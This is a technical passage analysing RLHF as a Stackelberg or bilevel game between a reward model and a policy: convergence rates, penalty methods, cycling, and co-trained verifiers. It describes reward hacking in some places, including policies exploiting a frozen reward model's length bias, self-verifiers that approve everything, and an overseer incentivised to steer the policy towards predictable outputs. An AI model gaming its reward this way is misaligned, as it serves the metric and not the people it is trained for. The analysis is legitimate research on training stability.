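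for a constant $C$ that depends on the starting point, the step sizes and the constants in the assumptions. The O(1/T) rate bounds an average squared gradient. If $C$ were 1, the average squared gradient after 100 rounds would be at most 0.01, which corresponds to a typical gradient of 0.1. Reducing that to 0.01 would take 10,000 rounds. The bound doesn't guarantee that the last reward model is the best one, or that any of them is near an optimum. It also allows the parameters to drift forever. If labellers always prefer one response to another, for example, the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss shrinks towards zero while the score gap keeps growing.

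The number of rounds also understates the computation required. The number of policy steps per round varies over the run, and the form of the bound matches a schedule in which that number grows by one each round. On that schedule, $T$ rounds would take about $T^2/2$ policy steps. Chakraborty and colleagues also assume that the algorithm knows the gradients and Hessians exactly, so the theorem doesn't account for sampling error.

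A-PARL was tested in 2023 on simulated robots, including a walker and arms that open doors and press buttons. A simulated teacher chose between pairs of trajectories using the task's true reward, but was designed to make some mistakes and be somewhat short-sighted. A-PARL performed nearly as well as a policy trained on the true reward and needed up to 63% fewer samples than existing methods. It learned to open the door at a stage of training when PEBBLE, a leading method that refits the reward model, was still stuck. These results show that the approach could work with small policies and a known reward, but in this form it doesn't scale to language models.

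### Avoiding the Hessian

The obstacle is the size of the Hessian, which has one entry for every pair of parameters. Saxena and colleagues left PARL out of their robot experiments for this reason. Each of their policy networks had about 2.6 million parameters, so the Hessian would have had about seven trillion entries, or nearly 30 terabytes at four bytes each. Approximations avoid storing the Hessian, but each update of the reward model then needs several compute-intensive passes through the policy's training objective.

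Penalty methods avoid second derivatives by relaxing the requirement that the policy best-responds. Shen and colleagues let the leader choose both the reward model and a policy, and charge it λ times that policy's shortfall from the best response:

$$\max_{\phi,\pi}\; f(\phi,\pi)-\lambda\Big[\max_{\pi'}J(\phi,\pi')-J(\phi,\pi)\Big].$$

The derivative of the shortfall with respect to φ is the average reward gradient under the best response minus the average under π, so computing it requires both policies but no Hessian.

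The one-parameter loop shows why this works. For a fixed $w$, the best response is $y=w/\beta$. The second policy settles slightly to one side of it, in the direction that the leader would like the response to move. Multiplying the displacement by λ gives the leader's gradient. At $k=0.5$ and β = 0.4 it is

$$\frac{\lambda}{1.4+0.4\lambda}\,(1-1.4y).$$

The exact hypergradient has 2.5 in place of the fraction, which is 1.85 at λ = 10 and 2.42 at λ = 100, so a larger λ gives a more accurate gradient. But a larger λ also shrinks the displacement, and λ multiplies any sampling noise in the two policies. Saxena and colleagues say this trade-off is why an earlier penalty method needed more samples.

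Shen and colleagues prove that a penalty weight λ proportional to 1/δ keeps the policy within δ of its optimal value. An alternative penalty, based on the optimal long-run value of each action, needs only a λ proportional to $1/\sqrt\delta$, but works only if the policy's objective includes a regulariser such as the KL penalty. Their convergence theorem bounds the average squared gradient of the penalised objective, and the number of updates grows in proportion to λ. They show that local and global optima of the penalised problem correspond to approximate optima of the original one, but the algorithm guarantees only a small gradient, which could also occur at a saddle point.

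In experiments on ten randomly generated Stackelberg games with 100 states, where the leader's objective was its own return, the leader earned more with their method than when each side followed its own gradient. They also trained Atari agents on preferences generated from the game score. Their method beat the original 2017 version of iterated RLHF on BeamRider and Ms. Pac-Man, and finished level with it on Seaquest, with steadier training.

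With a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, the closed-form best response offers a simpler route. Differentiating its logarithm gives

$$\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(y)=\frac1\beta\Big(\frac{\partial r(y)}{\partial\phi}-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\phi}\Big[\frac{\partial r}{\partial\phi}\Big]\Big).$$

The Hessian no longer appears because the formula already contains the solution to the policy's optimisation problem. If we treat a language model's whole response as one action, an overseer can estimate the right-hand side by sampling responses and differentiating the reward model. The factor 1/β makes the estimate large and noisy when β is small.

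The July 2026 method by Saxena and colleagues uses this idea for tasks with many steps. In these tasks, an action also affects later rewards, so they train a second network to predict the long-run sum of reward gradients, much as other algorithms predict the long-run sum of rewards. They never compute the Hessian, but they still assume it is invertible at the optimum the policy has reached, so that the policy's response changes smoothly. The method needs about 1/ε updates and $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples to bring the average squared gradient within ε of a floor set by the limits of their networks. With 500 preference labels, it outperformed the earlier penalty method on two simulated robots. They didn't compare it with refitting, so we can't tell from this experiment what anticipation added.

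Shen and colleagues point out a connection with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. If each response is a single action and the policy can represent any distribution, the closed form expresses the reward in terms of the policy. Substituting that expression into the leader's objective gives DPO's loss, except that the pairs come from the current policy instead of a fixed dataset.

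Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, combine a penalty with an entropy bonus that fades over time. As the bonus vanishes, the policy approaches the most random of its optimal policies, which resolves any ties. They prove convergence to a stationary point of the original problem without the bonus. Their bound on the smallest expected squared gradient so far falls like $k^{-1/10}$ after $k$ iterations, so halving it takes 1,024 times as many iterations. If the bonus stays fixed, the bound falls like $k^{-1/3}$, and halving it takes 8 times as many. The fixed version is closer to RLHF, where developers want to keep the penalty. The algorithm updates the policy and the reward model together, with larger steps for the policy, and never waits for the policy to finish re-optimising.

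The proof assumes that the Hessian is invertible for every policy, with or without the bonus. Without the bonus, this assumption fails even for a choice between two responses. If a single parameter sets the log-odds, the second derivative of the expected reward is zero when the policy gives both responses equally often.

| Method | How it finds the response term | Main conditions on the policy's problem | Guarantee for the leader |
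|---|---|---|---|
| Fiez and colleagues | Exact hypergradient | Exact best response, invertible Hessian | Converges to a local Stackelberg solution |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Hessian | Unique optimum, PL, eigenvalues bounded away from zero, exact derivatives | Average squared gradient at most $C/T$ |
| Shen and colleagues | Penalty on the policy's shortfall | Finite states and actions, regularised policy, nearly exact best response | Average squared gradient of the penalised objective at most $C\lambda/K$ after $K$ updates, plus an error from the inexact best response |
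| Saxena and colleagues | Closed-form policy | PL, invertible Hessian at the chosen optimum | Average squared gradient at most ε after about $1/\varepsilon$ updates, plus a floor |
| Zeng and colleagues, fixed bonus | Penalty | PL, invertible Hessian everywhere | Smallest squared gradient falls like $k^{-1/3}$ |
| Zeng and colleagues, fading bonus | Penalty | Same, with a PL constant that weakens as the bonus fades | Smallest squared gradient falls like $k^{-1/10}$ |

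### The incentive to produce predictable pairs

When applied to learning from human preferences, all four bilevel methods give the leader the same objective as PARL, which is the reward model's accuracy in predicting labels on pairs the policy generates. The leader can raise that accuracy by predicting better or by steering the policy towards pairs whose labels are easy to predict, as with the coin whose bias depended on the forecast.

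In one example, the policy chooses between two responses, A and B. A's true score is 3 higher than B's, so labellers prefer A about 95% of the time. The reference policy gives each response half the time, and β is 1. The overseer compares two independent samples from the policy. The label can be predicted better than chance only when the samples differ. When they are the same, the label is a coin flip and the expected loss is 0.693 for every reward model.

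| | Refitting overseer | Anticipating overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Score gap between A and B | 3 | 1.16 |
| How often the policy gives B | 5% | 24% |
| Share of mixed pairs | 9% | 36% |
| Loss on mixed pairs | 0.191 | 0.328 |
| Overall loss | 0.648 | 0.560 |

The refitting overseer takes the mix of pairs as given and finds the true gap. The anticipating overseer understates A's advantage so that the policy keeps producing B. Its predictions for mixed pairs get worse, but there are four times as many, so its overall loss falls. It does better than the refitting overseer on its own objective, as the classical result implies, but worse by the labellers' preferences.

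A small β makes the effect much larger. At β = 0.1, a refitted reward model would lead the policy to give B about once in ten trillion responses. The anticipating leader would cut the gap to about 0.15, and the policy would give B 18% of the time. Discarding identical pairs would remove the incentive in this example because only one kind of pair would be left. With three or more responses, the leader could still change the mix of pairs, for instance by keeping a terrible response in use because labellers always agree about it.

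The one-parameter loop has a similar trap. Suppose the leader minimises the squared error of its predicted utility at the policy's response. With $k=0.5$ and β = 0.4, the error is zero at $y=1.11$ and at $y=0$, the reference answer, where utility and prediction are both zero. If the leader reduces the error in small steps from any positive starting response below 0.556, the policy returns to the reference answer, where the leader's prediction is exact but the policy has learned nothing.

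Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this kind of incentive in ordinary predictors in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is their term for a change in a learner's data caused by its own behaviour. In one test, a learner predicted two random quantities, both with a mean of zero, so the best guess for each was zero. But whenever its guess for one of them exceeded 0.5, the other lost all its randomness on the next step. The learner could therefore accept a larger error now to make its next task easier.

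Plain gradient descent almost never exploited this. Adding population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, often produced learners that did exploit it by making the bad guess, especially when populations were large and replacement was frequent. The loss function was the same in both cases, but the outer selection process could favour learners that had made their own data easier.

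The comparison with Krueger and colleagues' work is close, though they didn't study reward models. A refitting overseer resembles their plain learner, since its gradient ignores how the reward model affects the data. PARL's gradient includes that effect. A developer could also create the incentive without computing a hypergradient, for example by training several reward models, each with its own policy, and keeping the one that best predicts labels on its own policy's responses.

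They also tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that none of them benefits from the changes it has caused. In the simple tests, this reduced exploitation to nearly the level of plain learning. It didn't work well in their simulated news recommender, where population-based training had improved accuracy faster but also shifted users' interests further. The equivalent for reward models would be to score each one on responses from a policy trained against a different reward model.

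PARL's experiments count against the objection to some extent. Chakraborty and colleagues measured success by the true reward, and it went up, so any steering towards easy pairs did not outweigh the benefits in those tasks. But their criticism of earlier methods doesn't justify the response term. An overseer who refits on fresh labels already fits the reward model to the policy's latest behaviour. The response term only adds a reason to change that behaviour, which under this objective is to increase predictability. In the two-response example, the true preferences aren't a stationary point, because only the first part of the gradient is zero there.

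### A leader that values good responses

The framework itself allows a better objective. PARL's general version lets the designer choose how to evaluate the policy's behaviour, and Shen and colleagues describe a reward-shaping problem in which the leader maximises the return on the original task. For RLHF, the natural choice is the policy's average true utility $u$ minus the KL penalty. With the closed-form policy, the hypergradient for each prompt is then

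$$\frac{df}{d\phi}=\frac1\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\phi}\!\Big(u(y)-r(y),\;\frac{\partial r(y)}{\partial\phi}\Big).$$

We derived this ourselves, using the earlier covariance formula and the fact that β times the log-ratio of the policy to the reference equals the score minus a constant. The leader raises the scores of responses that the reward model underrates compared with the policy's other responses.

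The formula is closely related to ordinary refitting. For a pair of responses, the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss depends on the difference between the true and predicted preference probabilities. When score gaps are small, these probabilities are almost linear in the gaps, and averaging over pairs from the current policy gives β/2 times the hypergradient above. So an overseer who takes one small step on fresh comparisons, then lets the policy fully re-optimise, approximately follows the hypergradient of true utility minus the KL penalty without computing it. The approximation is worse for large gaps because the Bradley-Terry loss gives different weights to different pairs.

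In the one-parameter loop, suppose that responses scatter around their mean with a variance of 1, as the policy's cost implies, and that the overseer fits a line with a free intercept, so that only utility differences affect the slope. The fitted slope is then $1-2ky$ at the mean response, and the stable point at β = 0.4 is $w=0.286$, the same as the anticipating leader's. The earlier line was too steep because it had to pass through zero and match the level of utility as well. Full refitting still diverges here, since each round multiplies the deviation by −2.5, but small steps converge. The same change to the fit would remove the overshoot from the multi-dimensional example.

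This equivalence holds only if the policy can represent its closed-form best response and reaches it every round, and if the labels reflect true utility. Even then, the overseer can settle at a local optimum if the policy almost never gives a much better response. An overseer who replaces the labellers with a learned judge would be optimising the reward model, and through it the policy, against that judge's errors.

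## When the policy re-optimises only in part

Developers usually train a language model for a limited number of gradient steps, sometimes only one, before changing the reward model again, so the policy rarely reaches its best response. This weakens the earlier guarantees in two ways. First, the labels and the hypergradient come from a policy that is still changing, so they describe the best response only approximately. Second, the next reward model depends on the current policy as well as the current reward model. The current reward model therefore no longer determines the next one by itself, and an overseer that anticipates the policy's response is no longer performing gradient ascent on a single fixed function.

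### How close a few steps get

In the one-parameter loop, the policy maximises $wy-\beta y^2/2$. A gradient step of size $a$ moves its response from $y$ to $y+a(w-\beta y)$, which multiplies the distance from the best response by $1-a\beta$. With $a=0.5$, ten steps leave 11% of the original distance when $\beta=0.4$ and 60% when $\beta=0.1$. A small $\beta$ therefore slows the policy's approach to the best response, and it also makes the best response move further after each reward-model update.

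Chakraborty and colleagues prove a general version for PARL, under the assumptions described in the previous section. After $K$ policy steps, the squared distance from the best response is at most

$$C\,q^K Z,$$

where $C$ is a constant, $q$ is a number below 1, and $Z$ is the largest squared distance between the starting policy and any reward model's best response. If $q$ is 0.9, every 22 extra steps cut the bound about tenfold. The error in the hypergradient shrinks geometrically too. PARL's O(1/T) rate needs these errors to have a finite sum over the whole run, which is why the number of policy steps has to grow from round to round. With a fixed $K$, the same argument would leave a floor under the average squared gradient, proportional to $q^K$.

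The constant $Z$ covers the case where the policy starts each round far from its new best response. A policy that continues from the previous round starts much closer if the reward model has changed only slightly.

### A slow overseer and a fast policy

A policy that takes only one step per round can therefore stay near its best response if the reward model moves slowly enough. Suppose that $w$ rises by Δ each round and the policy then takes one step. The best response moves by Δ/β, the policy closes a fraction $a\beta$ of the gap, and the gap settles at

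$$\frac{(1-a\beta)\,\Delta}{a\beta^2}.$$

With $a=0.5$ and Δ = 0.01, the policy lags by 0.1 at β = 0.4 and by 1.9 at β = 0.1. The lag disappears as Δ becomes small relative to $a$.

Two-timescale methods shrink both players' step sizes, but they shrink the leader's faster, so the ratio of the leader's step to the follower's goes to zero. In one simulation, Fiez and colleagues used steps of $1/k$ for the leader and $1/k^{2/3}$ for the follower in round $k$. The leader's step was then a tenth of the follower's by round 1,000, and would be a hundredth by round 1,000,000. Eventually the leader moves so little between the follower's steps that it is effectively facing an exact best response.

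Fiez and colleagues prove this for a follower that takes noisy gradient steps. With probability one, the follower's distance from its best response goes to zero and the leader's path approaches the path it would take against an exact best response. The proof extends the noise and step-size assumptions from their exact-best-response result to both players. Both players must also stay within bounds, and for each fixed choice by the leader, the follower's gradient must lead to a single resting point from any start. If the leader's own path also has a single resting point that attracts it from everywhere, both players converge. For finite runs, Fiez and colleagues bound the probability that the players, once close enough to a stable Stackelberg equilibrium, enter any chosen small neighbourhood of it and stay there.

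Outside zero-sum games, the point where the players settle may not be a Stackelberg equilibrium. Fiez and colleagues warn that the players can also keep repeating the same cycle instead of settling.

The leader in these results follows the hypergradient, which accounts for the follower's reaction. In a simulation of two firms choosing how much to produce, the leader settled at 46 units and the follower at 26. When each firm followed only its own gradient, they settled at about 31 and 34. The game's formulas give the leader a profit of 1,058 with the hypergradient and 940 without it. If the leader had ignored the follower's reaction, moving slowly wouldn't have earned it the extra profit, because the firms would still have stopped at the Nash equilibrium. Similarly, an overseer who refits the reward model in small, infrequent steps gets a policy that nearly best-responds, but still ends up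 at the stable point that refitting leads to, even if that point is poor.

### Both sides moving at similar speeds

If neither side is much slower than the other, the loop can spiral outwards. The standard example is a game in which one player chooses $x$ to minimise $xy$ and the other chooses $y$ to maximise it. We can think of $y$ as the amount of some behaviour and $x$ as its score per unit. The policy increases the behaviour while $x$ is positive, and the overseer lowers $x$ while the policy shows the behaviour. The only equilibrium is at $x=y=0$. If both players take gradient steps of size η at the same moment, then

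$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta x_t.$$

The table follows them from $x=1$, $y=0$ with η = 0.5.

| Step | $x$ | $y$ | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.38 | 1.40 |
| 4 | −0.44 | 1.50 | 1.56 |
| 5 | −1.19 | 1.28 | 1.75 |
| 6 | −1.83 | 0.69 | 1.95 |

Squaring the two equations and adding them shows that every step multiplies $x^2+y^2$ by $1+\eta^2$, so the players always move away from the equilibrium. Smaller steps only slow this down. Over one full turn, the distance grows by a factor of about 4.5 at η = 0.5 and 1.37 at η = 0.1. If the players take turns, with $y$ responding to the updated $x$, and the step size is below 2, they go round a fixed ellipse forever.

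Slowing the overseer's updates isn't enough to make training settle here, because the policy has no best response. For any positive $x$, its payoff keeps rising as $y$ increases. A penalty of $\beta y^2/2$ gives the policy a finite best response, $y = x/\beta$. If the overseer updates slowly, $y$ then stays close to $x/\beta$ and the overseer reduces $x$ at a rate proportional to $x$, so both $x$ and $y$ approach zero.

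With simultaneous steps of size $\eta_x$ for the overseer and $\eta_y$ for the policy, the distance changes on average by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1+\eta_y(\eta_x-\beta)}$$

per step, as long as the players still circle the equilibrium. The spiral closes in when the overseer's step size is below β.

| Overseer's step | Policy's step | β | Average change in distance per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | +11.8% |
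| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | +2.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | +2.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | +0.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −7.8% |

Only the last combination converges. Slowing the policy instead of the overseer doesn't help, because the penalty acts through the policy's steps. A large enough penalty would make training converge without slowing either side. If the policy and the overseer take turns updating, any positive β is enough for convergence, provided the steps are fairly small.

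A penalty doesn't always prevent cycling in practice. In one of the generative adversarial networks that Fiez and colleagues saw cycling, the network that detects fakes was already being trained with a penalty on its weights.

### Systems that train both sides together

Several recent systems update a scoring model throughout the policy's training. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025), *RL Tango* (2025) and PRIME (Cui and colleagues, 2025) do so on maths problems with known answers. PRIME appears in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey that has since been updated. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated human preferences. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a reward model that labels its own training data.

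| System | When the scoring model changes | Labels it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Every training step, after the policy | Policy responses that a rule-based checker accepts, paired with incorrect rewrites by a language model |
| *RL Tango* | Once per three policy steps, after a 40-step warm-up | Whether its verdict on a solution matches the known answer |
| PRIME | On the same batches as the policy | Whether the final answer is correct |
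| Asghari and colleagues | After every 64 choices | Choices simulated by a larger reward model |
| *The Flip Side of RLHF* | Every training step, before the policy | Its own scores, with ambiguous cases removed |

None of these schedules matches the two-timescale theory. *RL Tango*, for instance, keeps both learning rates constant and equal and takes three policy steps per verifier step, so the ratio of verifier to policy updates stays fixed and never goes to zero. We have to judge the stability of these systems from experiments.

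Hong and colleagues compared an updated reward model with a frozen one. With Llama-3.2-1B as the policy, training against the frozen model cut average accuracy on five maths benchmarks from 38.5% to 24.8%, while training with the updated model raised it to 42.7%. In a run with another small policy, accuracy collapsed around step 120 as the frozen model's average score jumped to nearly 1. The updated model's scores stayed around 0.5.

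The updated reward model's accuracy on a separate benchmark stayed near 89.7%, varying by less than half a point. Constant updating therefore caused no obvious damage, though a fixed benchmark can't show whether the model remained accurate on the policy's newest responses. The rule-based checker may explain much of this stability. It rejects many correct answers, but 96% of the answers it accepts are correct, and a policy trained on the checker alone reached 42.2%.

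*RL Tango* also depends heavily on known answers. Its verifier writes a judgement of each step in a solution, and these judgements supply part of the policy's reward. In the main setup, the weight on the judgements starts at 0.1 and decays to 0.001, so the policy is optimising an almost fixed reward late in training. Adding the verifier raised average accuracy on five maths benchmarks from 37.0% to 46.1%. In a smaller test, where models had to join the last letters of words, *RL Tango* also tried freezing either the verifier or the policy. With the verifier frozen, the policy made no progress for 20 steps and finished below one trained without a verifier. The verifier soon stopped improving when the policy was frozen. In the main comparison, PRIME averaged 44.8% and *RL Tango* 49.5%, but final accuracy is weak evidence about stability.

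The experiment by Asghari and colleagues is closer to RLHF, because the labels are preferences and no checker can supply the right answer. They found that earlier online methods improved for a while and then "tank". A lower learning rate only delayed the collapse. Their remedy was to add a small positive number, ε, to the policy's training signal:

$$p-\tfrac12+\varepsilon.$$

Here $p$ is the reward model's predicted probability that a response beats the one it is paired with. The two responses in a pair would get equal and opposite signals without ε, which makes training raise the better response slightly more than it lowers the worse one. This may help because pushing down a bad response can move probability to other responses that are no better. Asghari and colleagues developed their algorithms by trial and error, so the result is evidence that this change works in their setting, not that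 such loops converge in general. Their penalty also keeps the policy close to a moving average of its recent versions, which limits how fast it moves but not how far it can eventually drift.

Freezing the scoring model isn't a safe alternative. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) found that a frozen verifier made more and more errors as the policy improved, while joint updates reduced them. But a verifier that keeps learning can settle on a useless rule. In *RL Tango*, most early solutions were wrong, and the verifier quickly learned to label every solution incorrect. Giving the rarer correct solutions more weight stopped this. *CoVerRL* (2026) reports the same collapse in a system without known answers, where accuracy after self-correction fell from about 45% to nearly zero. The CoVerRL method avoids this partly by training on equal numbers of positive and negative examples.

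The opposite collapse occurs when one network is both policy and verifier. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) explains that the network can raise its reward either by giving better answers or by judging them more leniently. With naive training, its verifier approved almost everything, and its score on an instruction-following benchmark fell by about 19 points over 400 steps. In all these cases the verifier may well have converged, but it gives nearly every response the same verdict, so the policy has almost nothing to learn from. A reward model that labels its own data, as in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, carries a related risk, because removing ambiguous cases leaves its confident mistakes in the training data.

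How much reliable feedback a system needs depends on how it fails. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) alternated a flawed verifier with one that was always right. When the flawed verifier only stalled progress, using the correct one every tenth step was mostly enough. When the flawed verifier caused a collapse, using the correct one every tenth step only slowed the collapse, but using it every second step prevented it.

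Researchers disagree about how often to change the scoring rule. *EvoRubrics* (2026) argues that updating a rubric, a list of grading criteria, once per pass through the data is too slow to keep up with the policy. But *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that performance on one task fell from 74.4% to 15.2% when a well-designed reward changed faster than the agents could adapt. Those agents learned off-policy, meaning partly from older behaviour, which probably makes rapid changes more harmful.

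Instead of following a fixed schedule, the system in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) starts improving its rubrics when the policy's rewards have been saturated for a while, and returns to training the policy when the rubrics stop improving. This is closer to the Stackelberg setting because each side gets time to respond, although saturated rewards don't prove that the policy has reached its best response. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) reports that a jointly trained model already answers tens of millions of WeChat Search requests a day.

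### Whether a partial response helps

Stopping the policy's optimisation early damps swings. At β = 0.4, full re-optimisation made the one-parameter refitting loop diverge. If the policy instead continues from its last response and takes at most nine steps of size 0.5 before each refit, the loop converges to $y=1.11$, the stable point that full re-optimisation never reached. With ten steps, it diverges. A policy that changes slowly also averages over successive reward models, so one noisy batch of labels is less likely to reverse its behaviour.

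But the outcome now depends on where each round starts. If the policy returns to the reference answer every time and takes five steps, it covers 67% of the distance to its best response. This has the same effect as raising β from 0.4 to 0.59, and the loop settles at $y=0.91$. If the policy continues from its last response, taking five steps per round only means that it reaches $y=1.11$ later. In this example the lower response is better, with a utility minus cost of 0.33 compared with 0.25.

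When there are several equilibria, where the run starts can also affect which one it reaches. Fiez and colleagues simulated two players choosing positions on a circle, where each did best close to a favourite spot and far from the other player. The game had two Stackelberg equilibria, with the leader on one side of the spot or the other, and the starting positions determined which one the players reached. The leader's payoff was the same at both, but an overseer can't assume that two different policies would be equally good.

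A reward model that works well for a half-trained policy may fail when training continues. In *Oracles & Followers*, Gerstgrasser and Parkes (2023) point out that methods may not find a Stackelberg equilibrium if they stop the follower early or count the leader's payoff while the follower is still learning. They contrast Stackelberg methods with opponent shaping, in which a learner lets others adapt only "a little bit" between its own updates and exploits the way they learn.

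If the overseer in the one-parameter loop knows the policy will take exactly five steps from the reference answer, setting $w=0.425$ produces the ideal response, 0.714. If a developer later trains the policy to convergence on the same reward model, the response rises to 1.06, and utility minus cost falls from 0.357 to 0.272. Hong and colleagues saw the same danger when they trained a real language model against a frozen reward model. The policy's accuracy collapsed only around step 120, so a developer who stopped at step 100 would have had little reason to distrust the reward model.

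## Which side leads in real reward-model training

In most of the calculations so far, the overseer is the leader, because the policy optimises against the reward model the overseer supplies. But the policy's responses also determine what the overseer learns next, so the policy could equally be the leader. Researchers disagree about which description is right, and the choice changes where training should settle in theory. In ordinary training, neither side behaves like a Stackelberg leader, because neither side's updates account for how the other will react.

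### A reward model that never changes

The simplest form of RLHF has a single round. The overseer moves first and the policy responds, as in a Stackelberg game, but training then ends, so only the policy's optimisation can converge.

Some developers use an existing reward model instead of fitting their own. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, scores the policy's fresh responses with an open reward model and adds a penalty for length. It takes prompts from a public preference dataset but doesn't use that dataset's human labels to train the policy. The reward model stays fixed while the policy trains on its scores.

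A fixed reward model has the practical advantage of giving the optimiser a stationary objective, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) points out. The risk is overoptimisation. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) tested this on tasks with checkable answers, using a frozen network as the reward. In healthy runs, the network's ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones showed no significant decline over 310 steps. Yet policies trained on its continuous scores got worse later in training because they exploited a bias related to length. A reward model that still ranks answers well can therefore be unsafe to optimise against.

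Other developers avoid reward models, so the game between policy and overseer doesn't arise. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning only on prompts whose answers a program can check, partly because noise from a trained reward model could dominate the learning signal.

### Repeated rounds without foresight

According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production RLHF is rarely a single pass, and developers keep updating the preference data and the reward models. Lambert notes that Meta documented five RLHF steps for Llama 2, and that leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude now go through many rounds. The developers of the most complex models haven't released full details of their training, so outsiders can't easily tell how often they update the reward model or how far the policy optimises between updates.

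The research system in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) shows one possible schedule, with two policy updates and one reward-model update per round. To limit overfitting, a new round doesn't simply continue fine-tuning the previous round's models.

In a standard training loop, the reward model and the policy each react only to the other's last update, so the loop can settle only at a stable point, which is also a Nash equilibrium. That point need not be a Stackelberg equilibrium, whichever side leads, because the leader might do better by moving away from it and letting the other side react.

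### Rival assignments of leader and follower

PARL makes the reward model the leader, as do Shen and colleagues. This suits an overseer who can estimate how the policy would behave under a candidate reward model. Shen and colleagues' framework also covers games between two agents, in which the leader's policy shapes the follower's rewards and environment.

Gauthier and colleagues reverse the roles and call the policy the natural leader, because its responses form the data used to fit the reward model. They credit this formulation to a 2024 paper by Makar-Limanov and colleagues. This description fits best when the overseer trains the reward model nearly to convergence between policy updates, because the reward model is then the side that best-responds.

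In a third proposal, studied by Pásztor and colleagues, both players are language-model policies and the overseer is not a player. A fixed preference model judges which response is better. The leader answers the prompt, and the follower sees that answer and tries to improve on it. A standard Stackelberg follower knows only the leader's probabilities. Because this one sees the actual answer, the leader gains nothing by randomising unless a KL penalty rewards it for doing so.

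Pásztor and colleagues train both players at once and give the follower the larger learning rate. A ratio of five worked best among the three they tried. Although the objective is concave for the leader and convex for the follower, the convergence guarantee covers only the average of the policies over training, so the final policies could still be circling the equilibrium.

In an experiment with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the preference model favoured the leader's answers over the starting model's 73% of the time, and the follower's 80% of the time. The follower's revisions beat the leader's answers 60.5% of the time. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the follower did better than the leader on a chat benchmark, but it scored 61.9% on a test of following precise instructions, compared with the starting model's 67.5%. The extra turn therefore improves what the judge measures but can harm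 other abilities.

Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stackelberg Game Preference Optimization for Data-Efficient Alignment of Language Models*, also make the policy the leader, but their follower is an imaginary adversary. The adversary can shift the preference data by an earth mover's distance of up to ε, choosing the shift that hurts the policy most. A policy that does well against this adversary should tolerate wrong labels. They prove that this policy's shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to ε for any shift within that limit.

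They also state that alternating best responses converge to the equilibrium at a geometric rate. But the adversary starts each round from its previous choice instead of the original data, so it can move another ε away every time. Because the policy's objective is linear in the distribution, the adversary would stop only at a distribution that is the worst of all for the policy, which is generally not the equilibrium they define. Their practical algorithm instead uses the policy itself to label new responses, then reweights the labels pessimistically. After three rounds from 2,000 human-labelled comparisons, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters won 40% of its comparisons on a benchmark judged by GPT-4. This is evidence that the method needs fewer human labels, but we can infer little from it about whether an overseer's retraining would settle.

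Training can also have no leader. In *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) distinguish methods in which both sides act in the same round from methods with an explicit order of moves. They put one adversarial loop between a policy and a reward model in the first group. Ordinary iterated RLHF takes turns, but the points where it settles are those of a game without a leader.

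### Update speed and the order of play

Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that the leader and follower roles depend on how fast each side adapts, and needn't come from the nature of the players. They study decision systems whose users adjust to them, such as spam filters.

The side that changes more slowly leads. If a company leaves its spam filter unchanged for months, spammers have time to find emails that get past it, so the company leads and must choose a filter that will still work after they adapt. If the company retrains every few hours while spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers lead. Their results for the week depend on the retrained filter, so they should choose an email that will do well after the company reacts. *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies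 the same principle to agents that learn a model of their environment. Either the policy or the model can lead, provided the leader learns slowly and the follower quickly.

Zrnic and colleagues prove that a slow decision-maker can reach its own Stackelberg equilibrium without knowing how users will react. It deploys a slightly altered model, waits for users to adapt, measures its loss and adjusts. If the loss after adaptation is a convex function of the model, the average excess loss over $T$ such trials is at most proportional to

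$$\sqrt{d}\;T^{-1/4},$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many trials. For an overseer, each trial would mean a policy optimisation and a fresh set of labels, so the method is far too slow for a reward model with billions of parameters.

If users take gradient steps from where they last stopped, a fixed number of steps between the company's updates is enough, because the users' remaining error shrinks as the company's changes get smaller. If users restart from an arbitrary point each time, the error never fades. This contrast carries over more directly to RLHF, where the policy can either continue from the previous round or restart each time.

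As with the two firms in the previous section, a slow side gains a leader's advantage only if it anticipates the other's reaction. We can compare both orders of play in the one-parameter loop with $k=0.5$ and β = 0.4. Suppose the faster side always best-responds, while the slower side moves in small steps and either ignores that reaction or anticipates it.

| Slower side | Anticipates the reaction? | Reward slope $w$ | Response $y$ | Utility minus cost |
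|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer | No | 0.444 | 1.11 | 0.247 |
| Overseer | Yes | 0.286 | 0.714 | 0.357 |
| Policy | No | 0.444 | 1.11 | 0.247 |
| Policy | Yes | 0.643 | 0.714 | 0.357 |

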